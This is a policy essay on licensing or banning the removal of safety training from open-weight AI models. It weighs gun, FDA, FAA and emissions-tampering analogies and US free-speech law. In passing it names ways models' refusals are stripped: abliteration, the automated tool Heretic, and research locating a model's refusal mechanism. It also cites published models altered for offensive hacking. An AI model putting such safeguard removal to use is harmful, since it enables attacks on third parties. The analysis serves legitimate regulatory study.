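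People who publish altered models for free also have users who depend on them. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but public hosting also serves people who would never have made the effort.

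Many of these publishers use pseudonyms. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that an account called Audnai had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". (*Abliteration* is a method of removing a model's refusals.) A month later the account was still offering an unrestricted version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 and another altered GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests. A regulator can see what Audnai publishes, but can't take fingerprints or inspect premises without knowing who runs the account. The host may have an email address or connection records that identify that person, but a careful publisher can make sure they don't.

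Users of altered models also depend less on a particular modifier's skill than gun owners do. Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model could determine whether it refused a request, and Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's program Heretic now removes safety training automatically. If everyone who publishes small altered models stopped, many of their users could make replacements at home, while someone who wanted a rifle barrel threaded would still need a lathe and to know how to use it.

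The largest models are a partial exception. Running GLM-5.3 takes far more computing power than most people own, so most people who alter a model that large would have to rent chips from a cloud company, which usually knows who is paying. A clumsy alteration can also damage a large model's performance, so fewer people can do the work well and more users have to rely on them. The claim that the people who modify models can be identified, and that users need them, is therefore most plausible for the most capable models. It is much less plausible for small models, which make up most of those published.

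### Copying

Each alteration changes only one gun, so an unlicensed gunsmith can alter only a limited number in a year. If 100 unlicensed gunsmiths each alter 100 guns a year, and a new law leads 95 of them to get a licence or stop, the number of guns altered without a licence falls from 10,000 to 500 a year.

Suppose that 100 people each publish a safety-removed version of the same model, and 95 of them stop because of the law. Five versions remain online, and anyone can still download one. Compliance is 95% in both cases, but the supply of altered models has barely changed. This is the most important difference between the two trades, and better inspections would not remove it.

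The example is slightly unfair to licensing. Developers release new models every few months, and somebody has to alter each one. If fewer people did this, users might wait longer, search harder or end up with a worse version. Delay can be valuable. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar, according to Fasano and colleagues. That restriction, however, held back a new level of ability for about five months. Automated tools can alter a new model quickly, so a licence would probably delay the altered version by much less.

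A licence could also require publishers to control who downloads their models. Audnai already makes users accept conditions before downloading the altered GLM-5.3, and a host could add an identity check at that point. The check would have to work every time, because a single approved user could post the files elsewhere.

### Tracing

A gun left at a crime scene usually has a serial number that police can trace, whereas the victim of a cyberattack usually has only network records and perhaps some malicious code. The NCSC says the current AI hacking software is easy to detect, though it warns that future versions may be stealthier. But detecting an attack does not reveal which model the attacker is using or who altered it.

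Investigators could learn more if they seized the attacker's computer and found the model on it, but by then they would already have a suspect. Tracing a gun can help police look for a suspect, whereas tracing a model would usually begin with the suspect and lead back to a publisher who had never met him.

Licensing could help regulators investigate attacks that use altered models. If several unrelated attackers had the same altered model, a regulator would know which publisher to investigate, and a licensing record would supply a name and address. But only licensed publishers would have a record, and someone who advertises a model for criminal use is unlikely to apply for a license.

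### Borders

A US licence would not bind someone who fine-tunes models in another country. Guns also cross borders, but somebody has to carry or ship them, and customs officers can seize them on the way. A person in Ohio can download an altered model from a foreign site without the risk of seizure.

MacCarthy thinks people exaggerate this problem. An attacker would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these companies. The argument is persuasive for the largest models, which few people have the hardware to run, but wrong for small ones, which people can pass to each other directly and run on a laptop.

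MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities, and suggests cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two governments already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. An agreement on altered models would be harder because China would have to restrain not only criminals but also its own companies, which routinely release capable models with few safeguards.

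Existing US law would not fill the gap. As Stout explains, putting a foreign company on the Entity List restricts exports to it but does not stop Americans from downloading a model the company has made public. A president who tried to ban the file under emergency economic powers would face an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress could ban downloading certain models, but the government would then be policing users, who far outnumber modifiers and are harder to find.

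### Costs to legitimate modifiers

If a licence covered only people who knowingly and significantly weaken a powerful model's safeguards, most fine-tuners would not need one. Those who did, such as security firms, could probably afford a fee similar to the $200 a new gunsmith pays.

The licence fee would be the smallest part of the cost of complying. A modifier would have to work out whether the rule applied, test the model before and after the change, keep records and perhaps pay a lawyer. These costs depend little on the size of the business. If they came to $20,000, a large company would hardly notice, but a two-person firm might abandon the project. Some people the law did not cover would also give up because they could not be sure it didn't apply to them. Gunsmiths can ask ATF, which has decades of rulings on what their licence covers, but a new AI agency would start with none.

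Researchers would mind the delay more than the fee. ATF has 60 days to decide on a gunsmith's application, which is tolerable for someone opening a shop. But a researcher who waited that long before fine-tuning a new model to test it for dangerous abilities might finish after thousands of people had downloaded it. Licensing the laboratory would be better than approving each model, because a licensed laboratory could start work the day a model is released.

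Several critics argue that restrictions would hurt defenders. Stout says a $200-a-month subscription to a leading model cannot protect billions of devices, and thinks open models running locally may be the only affordable way to detect phishing or review security logs on that scale. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got results comparable to Mythos Preview's by running several older open-weight models in parallel on the same software.

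These are good reasons not to ban open weights, but much weaker objections to requiring a licence to remove safety training, because a model can spot a phishing email with its safeguards in place. The burden would fall mainly on people who build exploits to test their own or their clients' systems. Some of them could get vetted access to a closed model, and others could use GLM-5.3 as released.

Stout also warns that a ban on open models would protect a small group of American companies from competition. A licence could have a similar but weaker effect if large developers met its conditions easily and small ones struggled. *When guardrails go wrong*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses the makers of closed models of lobbying to hold back their open rivals. It describes open-source release as an established business strategy, "not a danger to be licensed and contained".

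It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive in the warning about GLM-5.3 from Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic sells a competing product. But other companies have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips that run them and has bought Hugging Face. A regulator would need its own tests of altered models, so that it didn't have to rely on either group's evidence when deciding who needed a licence.

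### Where the restricted activity goes

The R Street Institute argues that when the government restricts one model, users move to another. The export order of June 2026 kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days, which the institute says helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models. That seems likely, but the institute gives no figures for how many customers switched. Those customers had also lost an ordinary product they relied on. Requiring a licence to remove a model's safeguards would leave every unaltered model available, so most people would have no reason to switch.

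Licensing would give people who want altered models a reason to turn to foreign hosts or file-sharing networks, where nobody takes down the worst examples. If they did, researchers would lose sight of much of the activity, because their counts of models with safety controls removed come from Hugging Face's public pages. R Street Institute reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language sites were discussing how to strip its safety controls. A licensing law would have little effect on them.

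MacCarthy replies that driving dangerous models underground would make them as unattractive to ordinary users as anything else on the dark web. He is discussing a ban on models that fail a safety test, but a licence enforced by hosts would have a similar effect. Curious people would mostly lose interest while committed ones moved underground, and the regulator would know less about this smaller and more dangerous group.

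Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who does the damage. The NCSC's account offers some support for making access less convenient, because many of this autumn's attackers used cheap tools against basic weaknesses, and opportunists are easier to discourage than spies. But an opportunist who can't find an altered model can use an unaltered one that has few safeguards.

The burden of a narrow licence seems moderate. It would be easy to justify if the licence prevented much harm, but the problems of copying and tracing models make that doubtful. A broad licence covering all fine-tuning would be far more burdensome and prevent little extra harm. Either version would also have to survive a free-speech challenge.

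### The comparison with home-made guns

Supporters of a licence can fairly reply that gun law faces the same difficulties. People print gun parts at home, and police recoveries of conversion parts have risen steeply despite a complete ban. Supporters can argue that these failures are no reason for gun shops to stop keeping records, and that a licence for people who modify models should not be held to a higher standard.

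Home manufacture has weakened gun licensing but has not replaced the licensed trade. Police recovered far fewer suspected home-made guns in the six years to 2021 than the total number of guns they now ask ATF to trace in a single year. Home-made guns may have become more common since, but the gap suggests that most guns police want to trace still come from licensed manufacturers that put serial numbers on them.

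Gunsmith-style licensing would miss most of the supply of altered models, because the publisher is usually an amateur who gives the model away, and businesses such as Abliteration.ai are the exception. Removing safety training is therefore most like printing a gun conversion part at home, the gun problem that licences handle worst.

Printing gun parts is also slower than copying a model. Each part takes material and time to print, and police can seize it. The design file for a part is more like a model's weights, since anyone can copy it, but a person with the file still has to make the part. Someone who downloads an altered model needs only a computer that can run it.

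MacCarthy answers the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns by arguing that governments around the world have banned guns "to the great improvement of public safety", and that they ban copyright infringement and child abuse images even though offenders continue. He cites no evidence for the claim about guns, and governments can collect the guns they ban. Child abuse images are a better comparison because, like models, they are files that people can copy freely. The law has not eliminated them, but it lets police prosecute people who hold them and requires reputable companies to take them down. But this is a precedent for prohibition, not licensing, and altered models have legitimate users.

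### What a licence achieves when offenders ignore it

A licensing law could do some good even if every determined criminal ignored it, because prosecutors could charge an unlicensed seller without proving that a customer had used the model to attack anyone. The connection between an altered model and a particular crime is hard to prove.

Licensing would also simplify decisions for hosts, which could check a licence number much more easily than they could judge a publisher's purpose. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model with its refusals removed isn't necessarily designed for either. Weidmann says removal merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face took down one of Audnai's models and left others up, and did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why. Payment companies could also check licences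 before handling money for businesses that sell altered models.

A licensed business could lose its license, so it might check its customers and refuse the suspicious ones. Some evidence from gun dealers supports this, since the flow of new guns to criminals in Chicago fell after police stings and lawsuits against dealers there. The checks would affect only people who would rather pay $20 a month than use a free model.

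Licensing would not stop a foreign intelligence service or a capable criminal group, the attackers most likely to cause a catastrophe. Its benefits would come from discouraging casual users and supervising businesses, and most of those benefits do not require a licence. Congress could instead make it an offence to publish a version of a highly capable model with its safeguards removed, with exceptions for research and security work. That would help prosecutors and hosts nearly as much as licensing would. The application, fee and inspections would add a benefit only with people willing to identify themselves, who are probably the least dangerous modifiers.

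## Whether the US Constitution allows such a licence

Congress could probably license a business that removes models' safeguards for paying clients. It is much less clear whether Congress could license people who publish altered weights. Requiring a licence to publish instructions for altering a model would probably be unconstitutional. Courts test gun licences mainly against the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. They would test a licence for altered models mainly against the First Amendment right to free speech, because weights are files that people publish. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether weights count as speech.

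### Gun licences and the Second Amendment

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to own guns for self-defence. Lower courts then weighed each gun law's benefits against its burden on that right, until the Supreme Court rejected this approach in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). Courts now first ask whether the Amendment's text covers what the person wants to do. If it does, the government must show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation.

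Commercial gun licences have mostly survived challenges at the first step of the Second Amendment test. James Vlha and Travis Schlotterbeck built custom AR-15 rifles in California without a manufacturer's licence and sold some to undercover agents. In *USA v. Vlha*, Forrest (2025) wrote for the federal appeals court covering the western states that nobody has an independent right to sell guns. A seller can rely on the Amendment only if a rule meaningfully constrains customers' ability to get guns. The court found no such constraint, because licensed manufacturers made nearly 10 million guns in 2023 and ATF must license any applicant who meets the conditions. It left open challenges to licences with exorbitant fees or very long waits.

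The same court had earlier rejected a challenge to a county zoning rule that kept out a new gun shop, because residents could still buy guns elsewhere in the county. But it struck down California's limit of one gun purchase every 30 days. Several other appeals courts use a similar test. In *United States v. King* (2024), Judge Leeson, a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania, upheld the licence requirement for dealers and rejected the argument that the law was too vague because it sets no minimum number of sales. In June 2026 the western appeals court also upheld the requirement that non-citizens give an alien registration or admission number on the form for buying a gun, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Guns, Aliens, Indians, Registration Numbers, and John Jay* (2026).

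The law on home manufacture is less settled, because a person who makes a gun to keep is closer to the core Second Amendment right than a person who makes guns to sell. New Jersey bans 3D-printing a gun without a state manufacturer's licence. A trial court dismissed a Second Amendment challenge to that ban because the plaintiffs had not alleged that it stopped any of them from printing a gun. Judge O'Connor's narrow August ruling on unfinished guns favours home makers. The Supreme Court decided *Cargill* and *VanDerStok* on the wording of statutes, so those decisions do not settle the constitutional question.

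These cases offer little direct guidance on AI models. In the 1990s the State Department classed encryption software as a munition, but the programmer who challenged the department's controls on it relied on the right to free speech, not the right to bear arms.

### Prior restraint and levels of scrutiny

A *prior restraint* blocks communication before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. The classic example is an order forbidding publication, and courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

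Requiring people to get a licence before they speak is also a prior restraint. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call this kind *administrative* and note that courts will accept it if the law contains enough safeguards.

Courts also apply different *levels of scrutiny*, meaning how much the government must prove to defend a law:

| Level | When it usually applies | What the government must show |
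|---|---|---|
| Strict | The law restricts speech because of its subject or viewpoint | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate | The law restricts speech only incidentally, or only its time, place or manner | The law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict much more speech than necessary |
| Rational basis | The law regulates conduct that is not speech | The law has some reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |

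Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny and usually survive rational-basis review. The dispute over weights is therefore largely about which row of the table applies.

### The source-code cases

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The State Department refused him permission to publish the program or the paper describing it. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use *source code*, the text that programmers write and read, to express scientific ideas. The court said it was not deciding whether *object code*, the 1s and 0s that a machine runs, is speech.

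The court later withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but they never ruled. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding, though other courts have followed much of its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

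The government has often won on that basis. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the same court upheld a requirement that people selling software that gave automated trading advice register with a federal agency before marketing it to customers. *Vartuli* is probably the most useful precedent for a licence because it involved registration before sale.

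### The dispute over weights

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are more like object code than source code. A programmer can read a short program and understand the idea behind it, but even an expert can't do that with billions of numbers. People share weights mainly so that a computer can run them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, almost everything would be speech.

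*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, adds that no human writes the weights, and concludes that safety rules on weights should face intermediate scrutiny at most. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing weights as conduct.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) replies that a language model is data that represents a large body of speech. People choose the training data, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can itself be expressive. Paradis also thinks it should not matter that nobody can read weights directly,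 because nobody can read the etchings on a CD either, and the First Amendment protects music.

*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) extends the argument about editorial choice to guardrails, comparing a developer's decision about what a model should refuse to a newspaper's decision about what to print. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, still argues that code is speech and now applies that principle to export controls on language models.

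Rozenshtein is more persuasive about the numbers themselves. A CD player reproduces a particular recording, whereas a model can produce countless answers that contradict each other and that its developer never considered. But this does not refute Paradis's point about editorial choice, since a developer can deliberately give a model a point of view.

The editorial choice argument is weaker for most people who remove safety training. Someone who runs an automatic tool on a released model has not selected a body of text or tried to express anything. Perplexity had a better claim when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. A licence that covered any reduction in refusals would also cover Perplexity's work, and a court would probably see that as regulating political speech. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a licence only for reducing refusals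 on a few dangerous subjects, such as building biological weapons.

Users also have rights. Rozenshtein accepts that even if a video game's object code is not speech, the government could not ban the game's sale for that reason alone. He adds that most people who use AI models don't need the weights, because they can use a model on a company's servers. That argument is weaker for altered models, because closed services generally don't offer the public a model without refusals. A novelist who wants help with a violent scene might argue that the licence restricts a tool for writing. In a law review article, Salib argues that a model's output is not protected speech, but accepts that rules on tools for speech, such as loudspeakers, get some First Amendment review.

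### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns and gun parts, including a single-shot plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send anyone in the state files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient has a manufacturer's licence. The company argued that the law censored its speech.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not purely functional code "with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed had described its files too vaguely for the court to tell which kind they were. Some were plain text about gun laws and others were technical, and the complaint did not say which of the technical files were ready for a 3D printer. The company had declined an earlier chance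 to add detail, so the court upheld the case's dismissal.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for code that is expressive enough. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) presents the ruling as a victory for regulation. But the court did not decide whether New Jersey could restrict an expressive file, so the decision leaves more open than Everytown Law's title suggests.

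Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the court refused in April to rehear the case. Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court in August, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. The Supreme Court has never settled that question.

If other courts adopt this test, the result for weights may depend on who publishes them and why. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* explains that a plaintiff must give facts showing that the regulated use of the code communicates ideas. An academic who posts altered weights so that others can check a paper's findings could probably do that. Audnai, the account that labelled a model "abliterated for offensive cyber", would find it harder, because the label advertises what the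 model does.

A language model is also harder to call purely functional than a gun file. A printer uses the file to make an object, while most people use a language model to produce text to read. A court might therefore accept that weights have some expressive use but still uphold a restriction under intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*.

### What a licence would need to survive

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime anyway. That is sensible, because adding them at the start costs little and a court might otherwise strike down the whole scheme years later. Mark and Scher, who think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, also advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. They list four safeguards for an administrative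 prior restraint:

1. The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
2. The agency decides promptly.
3. An applicant can challenge a refusal in court.
4. The government has to justify the refusal.

They go slightly too far in saying that a licence doesn't need these safeguards if it is *content-neutral*, meaning that it regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court still required such a licence to have standards clear enough for a court to review decisions made under them.

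A gunsmith's licence would do fairly well on this list, though ATF's 60-day limit might be too long for speech. The proposal from Williams and colleagues has a bigger problem. It would require modifiers to prove that their models pose an acceptable risk, but to refuse a licence to publish, the government would probably have to prove that the risk is unacceptable. A test such as "significantly weakens the safeguards" would also need a more precise definition.

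The safeguards may not be enough if the licence depends on the content of a model's answers. To decide whether someone needed a licence, a regulator might ask the altered model how to make a pathogen and read its answer. Mark and Scher see a real chance that courts would call such a test content-based and apply strict scrutiny. They think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from training designated terrorist organisations, even in peaceful methods, without proof that an attack was imminent.

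*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is less helpful to the government than has been suggested. The law in that case covered support given to, or coordinated with, particular foreign groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently. Someone who posts weights online usually isn't working with any of the people who download them.

The government would also have to show that the licence was narrowly tailored, which would be difficult because a restriction can fail this test by covering too little as well as too much. Publishers could argue that the licence covers too little because GLM-5.3 complies with many hacking requests without any fine-tuning, and because one unlicensed copy can supply everyone.

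Record-keeping raises a separate issue because the First Amendment also limits when the government can make people speak. Courts used to be lenient about laws requiring businesses to disclose facts, but Lawfare explains that *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) and later developments have made such laws harder to defend. A rule requiring a firm to keep a private record of which model it altered should be easier to defend than one requiring a public statement about the model's dangers.

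Congress, rather than an agency, would also have to create the licence. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes rules of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that restrictions on releasing models would need a new statute. Thorlin (2026) likewise argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

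### Four acts that a licence could cover

A law could require a licence for several different acts, and the constitutional risk differs for each:

| Act | Main constitutional difficulty | How hard to license |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a client's model for a fee | Little, if the rule covers the service and not the client's speech | Easiest |
| Altering a model privately | The government has a weaker reason to intervene while nobody else has the model | Uncertain |
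| Publishing altered weights | Courts have not decided whether weights are speech | Harder |
| Publishing instructions | People read and discuss them, so they are usually speech | Hardest |

The government has the strongest case for licensing the paid service, because the contractor does technical work for a client. *Vartuli* also supports requiring sellers of some software to register. But charging money doesn't remove First Amendment protection. If it did, the government could license bookshops. A company that sells finished models to the public could make the same arguments as someone who gives them away, so a licence for contractors would be easier to defend in court than one for all commercial sellers.

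Altering a model in private looks more like conduct than speech, because the modifier isn't communicating with anyone. But if courts decided that weights were speech, the modifier could cite *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films at home. The government could answer that an altered model, unlike the films, is dangerous because of what it can do.

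A regulator would most want to control the publishing of altered weights, and no precedent settles whether the Constitution allows a licence for it. The government has mostly avoided a test case. Like the January 2025 rule on weights, export rules generally exempt what is already published. An essay in the Harvard Law Review links this exemption to First Amendment values. The export order of June 2026 covered only closed models.

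Other AI cases have not resolved the question. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a chatbot's output and ended in a settlement. Masnick and Gellis report in *strict scrutiny*, a collection of Techdirt posts, that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 over Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images. That case concerns a tool's use, not the publication of weights. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reports that Musk's side lost a September ruling because it had waited almost three months to sue.

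A narrower rule, based on New Jersey's gun-file law, would license the people who receive altered weights instead of the people who publish them. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses its files to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. A similar rule for weights would let researchers and security firms share them, but it would still end anonymous public downloads. A court would ask why less restrictive measures would not work.

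A licence to publish instructions would face the strongest objections. A paper that explains how refusals work is scientific speech, and source code that removes them is close to what Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. Paradis notes that courts have allowed governments to punish people for instructions on making illegal drugs or committing murder for hire. But a law that punishes someone for helping with a crime is easier to defend than one that makes every researcher seek permission before publishing.

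The closest precedent for stopping the publication of technical information in advance is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a trial judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. No higher court reviewed the order, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

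## Alternatives to licensing the person who modifies

Congress could regulate modified models without licensing the people who modify them. It could require approval for certain changes, ban them for everyone, hold the original developer responsible when a model is easy to convert, or put duties on the companies that distribute and run models. These rules don't depend on whether the modifier is in business, so they could all affect models that hobbyists alter and give away.

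### Approving the modification

The US Food and Drug Administration distinguishes between *servicing* a medical device and *remanufacturing* it. Servicing returns the device to the manufacturer's safety and performance specifications, as when a technician replaces an infusion pump's worn battery with an equivalent one. Remanufacturing significantly changes those specifications or the device's intended use. Altering the pump's software so that it delivers drugs faster than the manufacturer allowed would probably count as remanufacturing.

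A remanufacturer takes on a manufacturer's duties, which include registering with the FDA, running a quality system and reporting injuries. Some changes also need new FDA clearance. The FDA has generally not enforced these duties against firms that only service devices. Its guidance *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) tells firms to classify each job by its effect on the device.

Under US gun law, the licence a gunsmith needs depends largely on who owns the gun and whether it is for sale, whereas the FDA's rule applies to a medical pump regardless of who owns it.

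There is some evidence that the FDA's distinction between servicing and remanufacturing reflects a difference in danger. In 2018 the agency reviewed complaints that poor servicing had harmed patients and found that most of them concerned remanufacturing. It did not find enough evidence to say whether servicing itself was a widespread problem. The review also shows how often people in the trade misclassify jobs.

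Aviation regulators go further and approve major changes in advance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a *type certificate* for an aircraft design that meets its safety standards. Anyone else who wants to make a major change to that design needs a *supplemental type certificate*. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect whether the aircraft is safe to fly. Williams and colleagues explain that regulators may treat the result as a new aircraft if a change is extensive enough, such as a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software.

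A supplemental type certificate approves a design change, so its holder can let other people make the same change to hundreds of aircraft. This approach would suit AI because a regulator could test one modified model and approve every identical copy. A hospital that downloaded an approved medical version would not have to repeat the testing.

The FAA also lets hobbyists fly aircraft they build themselves under an experimental certificate, without a type certificate, but they may not carry paying passengers. A comparable rule for AI might let researchers alter a model freely as long as they did not publish the altered version or sell access to it.

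Developers publish a model's test scores, intended uses and sometimes refusal rates, but they rarely commit to a specification with limits that a modified version must stay within. Williams and colleagues suggest something close to an engineering tolerance. Developers would build "buffers" into their safety arguments to allow for likely modifications, and state when a modifier is likely to have gone beyond them.

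Suppose a developer specified that its model must refuse at least 90% of dangerous biology requests, and a company's fine-tuned version refuses 92%. If a regulator tested that version with 100 requests, the measured refusal rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points (√(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 100) = 0.027), and the model would wrongly fail about one time in six. With 1,000 requests, it would wrongly fail about one time in 100. Deliberately removing safety training usually lowers the refusal rate enough for a 100-request test to detect.

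The harder problem with requiring approval for departures from the original specification is that the specification itself may be bad. Perplexity's uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1 departed from the specification and might have needed approval, whereas a modifier who preserved GLM-5.2's willingness to build exploits would not have departed from it. Medical devices and aircraft have to meet a regulator's safety standard before anyone repairs or modifies them, but AI models have no equivalent of an aircraft's type certificate.

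A regulator could set a minimum standard, but many original models might fail it before anyone modified them. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest a re-approval process for major modifications only if the original models also need approval. Approving modifications is sensible mainly as an addition to a system that approves releases. It would be easiest to enforce against hospitals, banks and other organisations that have to show a regulator or an insurer what they are using, whereas an anonymous modifier would not apply for approval.

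### Banning particular modifications for everyone

The Clean Air Act makes it illegal to knowingly remove or disable a vehicle's emissions controls. It also bans making, selling or fitting a *defeat device*, which is a part with a principal effect of defeating those controls, if the person knows or should know that it is for that use. The ban once covered mainly manufacturers, dealers, repair businesses and fleet operators. Congress extended it to everyone in 1990 after finding the same gap that a gunsmith-style licence would leave for hobbyists.

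Tampering with emissions controls often means changing software. DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026) gives the example of electronic "tuners" that reprogram a vehicle. This can increase power and improve mileage, and CBS News describes a robust black market in defeat devices. The driver benefits, while everyone nearby breathes the exhaust. Removing a model's safety training has a similar appeal, since the user gets a model that refuses fewer requests and other people bear much of the risk.

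The ban on removing emissions controls from vehicles has not worked especially well. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, roughly 15% of those built with them. The ban may still have deterred many other owners, but the estimate does not measure that.

Enforcement has since weakened. Prosecutors used to bring criminal cases against some sellers and workshops. In 2022, for example, the co-owners of an Alaska business pleaded guilty (Department of Justice, *Co-Owners of Arm Rippin Toys Plead Guilty to Clean Air Act Violation*, 2022). In January 2026 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, ended criminal investigations and prosecutions for this kind of tampering (Guillén, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*, 2026).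 The department said it wanted to avoid "overcriminalization" but would still bring civil cases "when appropriate" (Fleet Maintenance, *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting*).

The change also helped people who had already been convicted. In March a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented the company. In July President Trump pardoned nine people with Clean Air Act convictions related to tampering (Guillén, 2026, *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*). Public health advocates objected to the rollback, while people in the industry said truckers and parts makers had needed clearer rules (Reichley, 2026, *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern*). Tampering is still illegal, but a workshop that does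 it now risks a fine rather than prison.

A few violators can do much of the damage. Many diesel trucks need a fluid that cleans nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and their software cuts engine power if the fluid runs out. In July EPA proposed to remove that power cut. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026), which seven other environmental groups joined, estimates that if 2% of heavy trucks ran without the fluid, nitrogen oxide emissions from all heavy trucks between 2027 and 2055 could rise by up to 38%. The groups oppose the proposal and assumed the 2% figure, but the arithmetic is plausible because they say a truck without the fluid can emit up to 100 times as much. Altered AI models are a worse case, since one published copy can supply every user.

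Congress could similarly make it illegal to knowingly disable a capable AI model's safeguards, or to distribute software whose main effect is to disable them. That would cover an automatic tool such as Heretic, but not ordinary fine-tuning software. The machine-gun definition covers a single part only if its sole purpose is to convert a weapon into a machine gun. The AI rule would be broader, so sellers could not avoid it by adding a harmless function. But publishing such software may be protected speech.

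The Clean Air Act bans removing emission controls that the law required the manufacturer to install. US law does not generally require developers to train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Without such a requirement, a ban on removing safeguards would penalise someone who removed them from a careful developer's model but not a developer who released an equally dangerous model with no safeguards.

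Britain has passed a narrower ban that directly concerns fine-tuned models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. The term covers programs, electronic information and services, so it clearly includes a model's weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence does not require a profit motive, and it also applies to UK nationals and companies acting abroad.

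Making or possessing child sexual abuse images was already illegal in Britain, but the models used to generate them were legal. Offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child and selling the results, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds such material and has it removed, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. By the middle of 2026, it had found more AI-generated images than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026).

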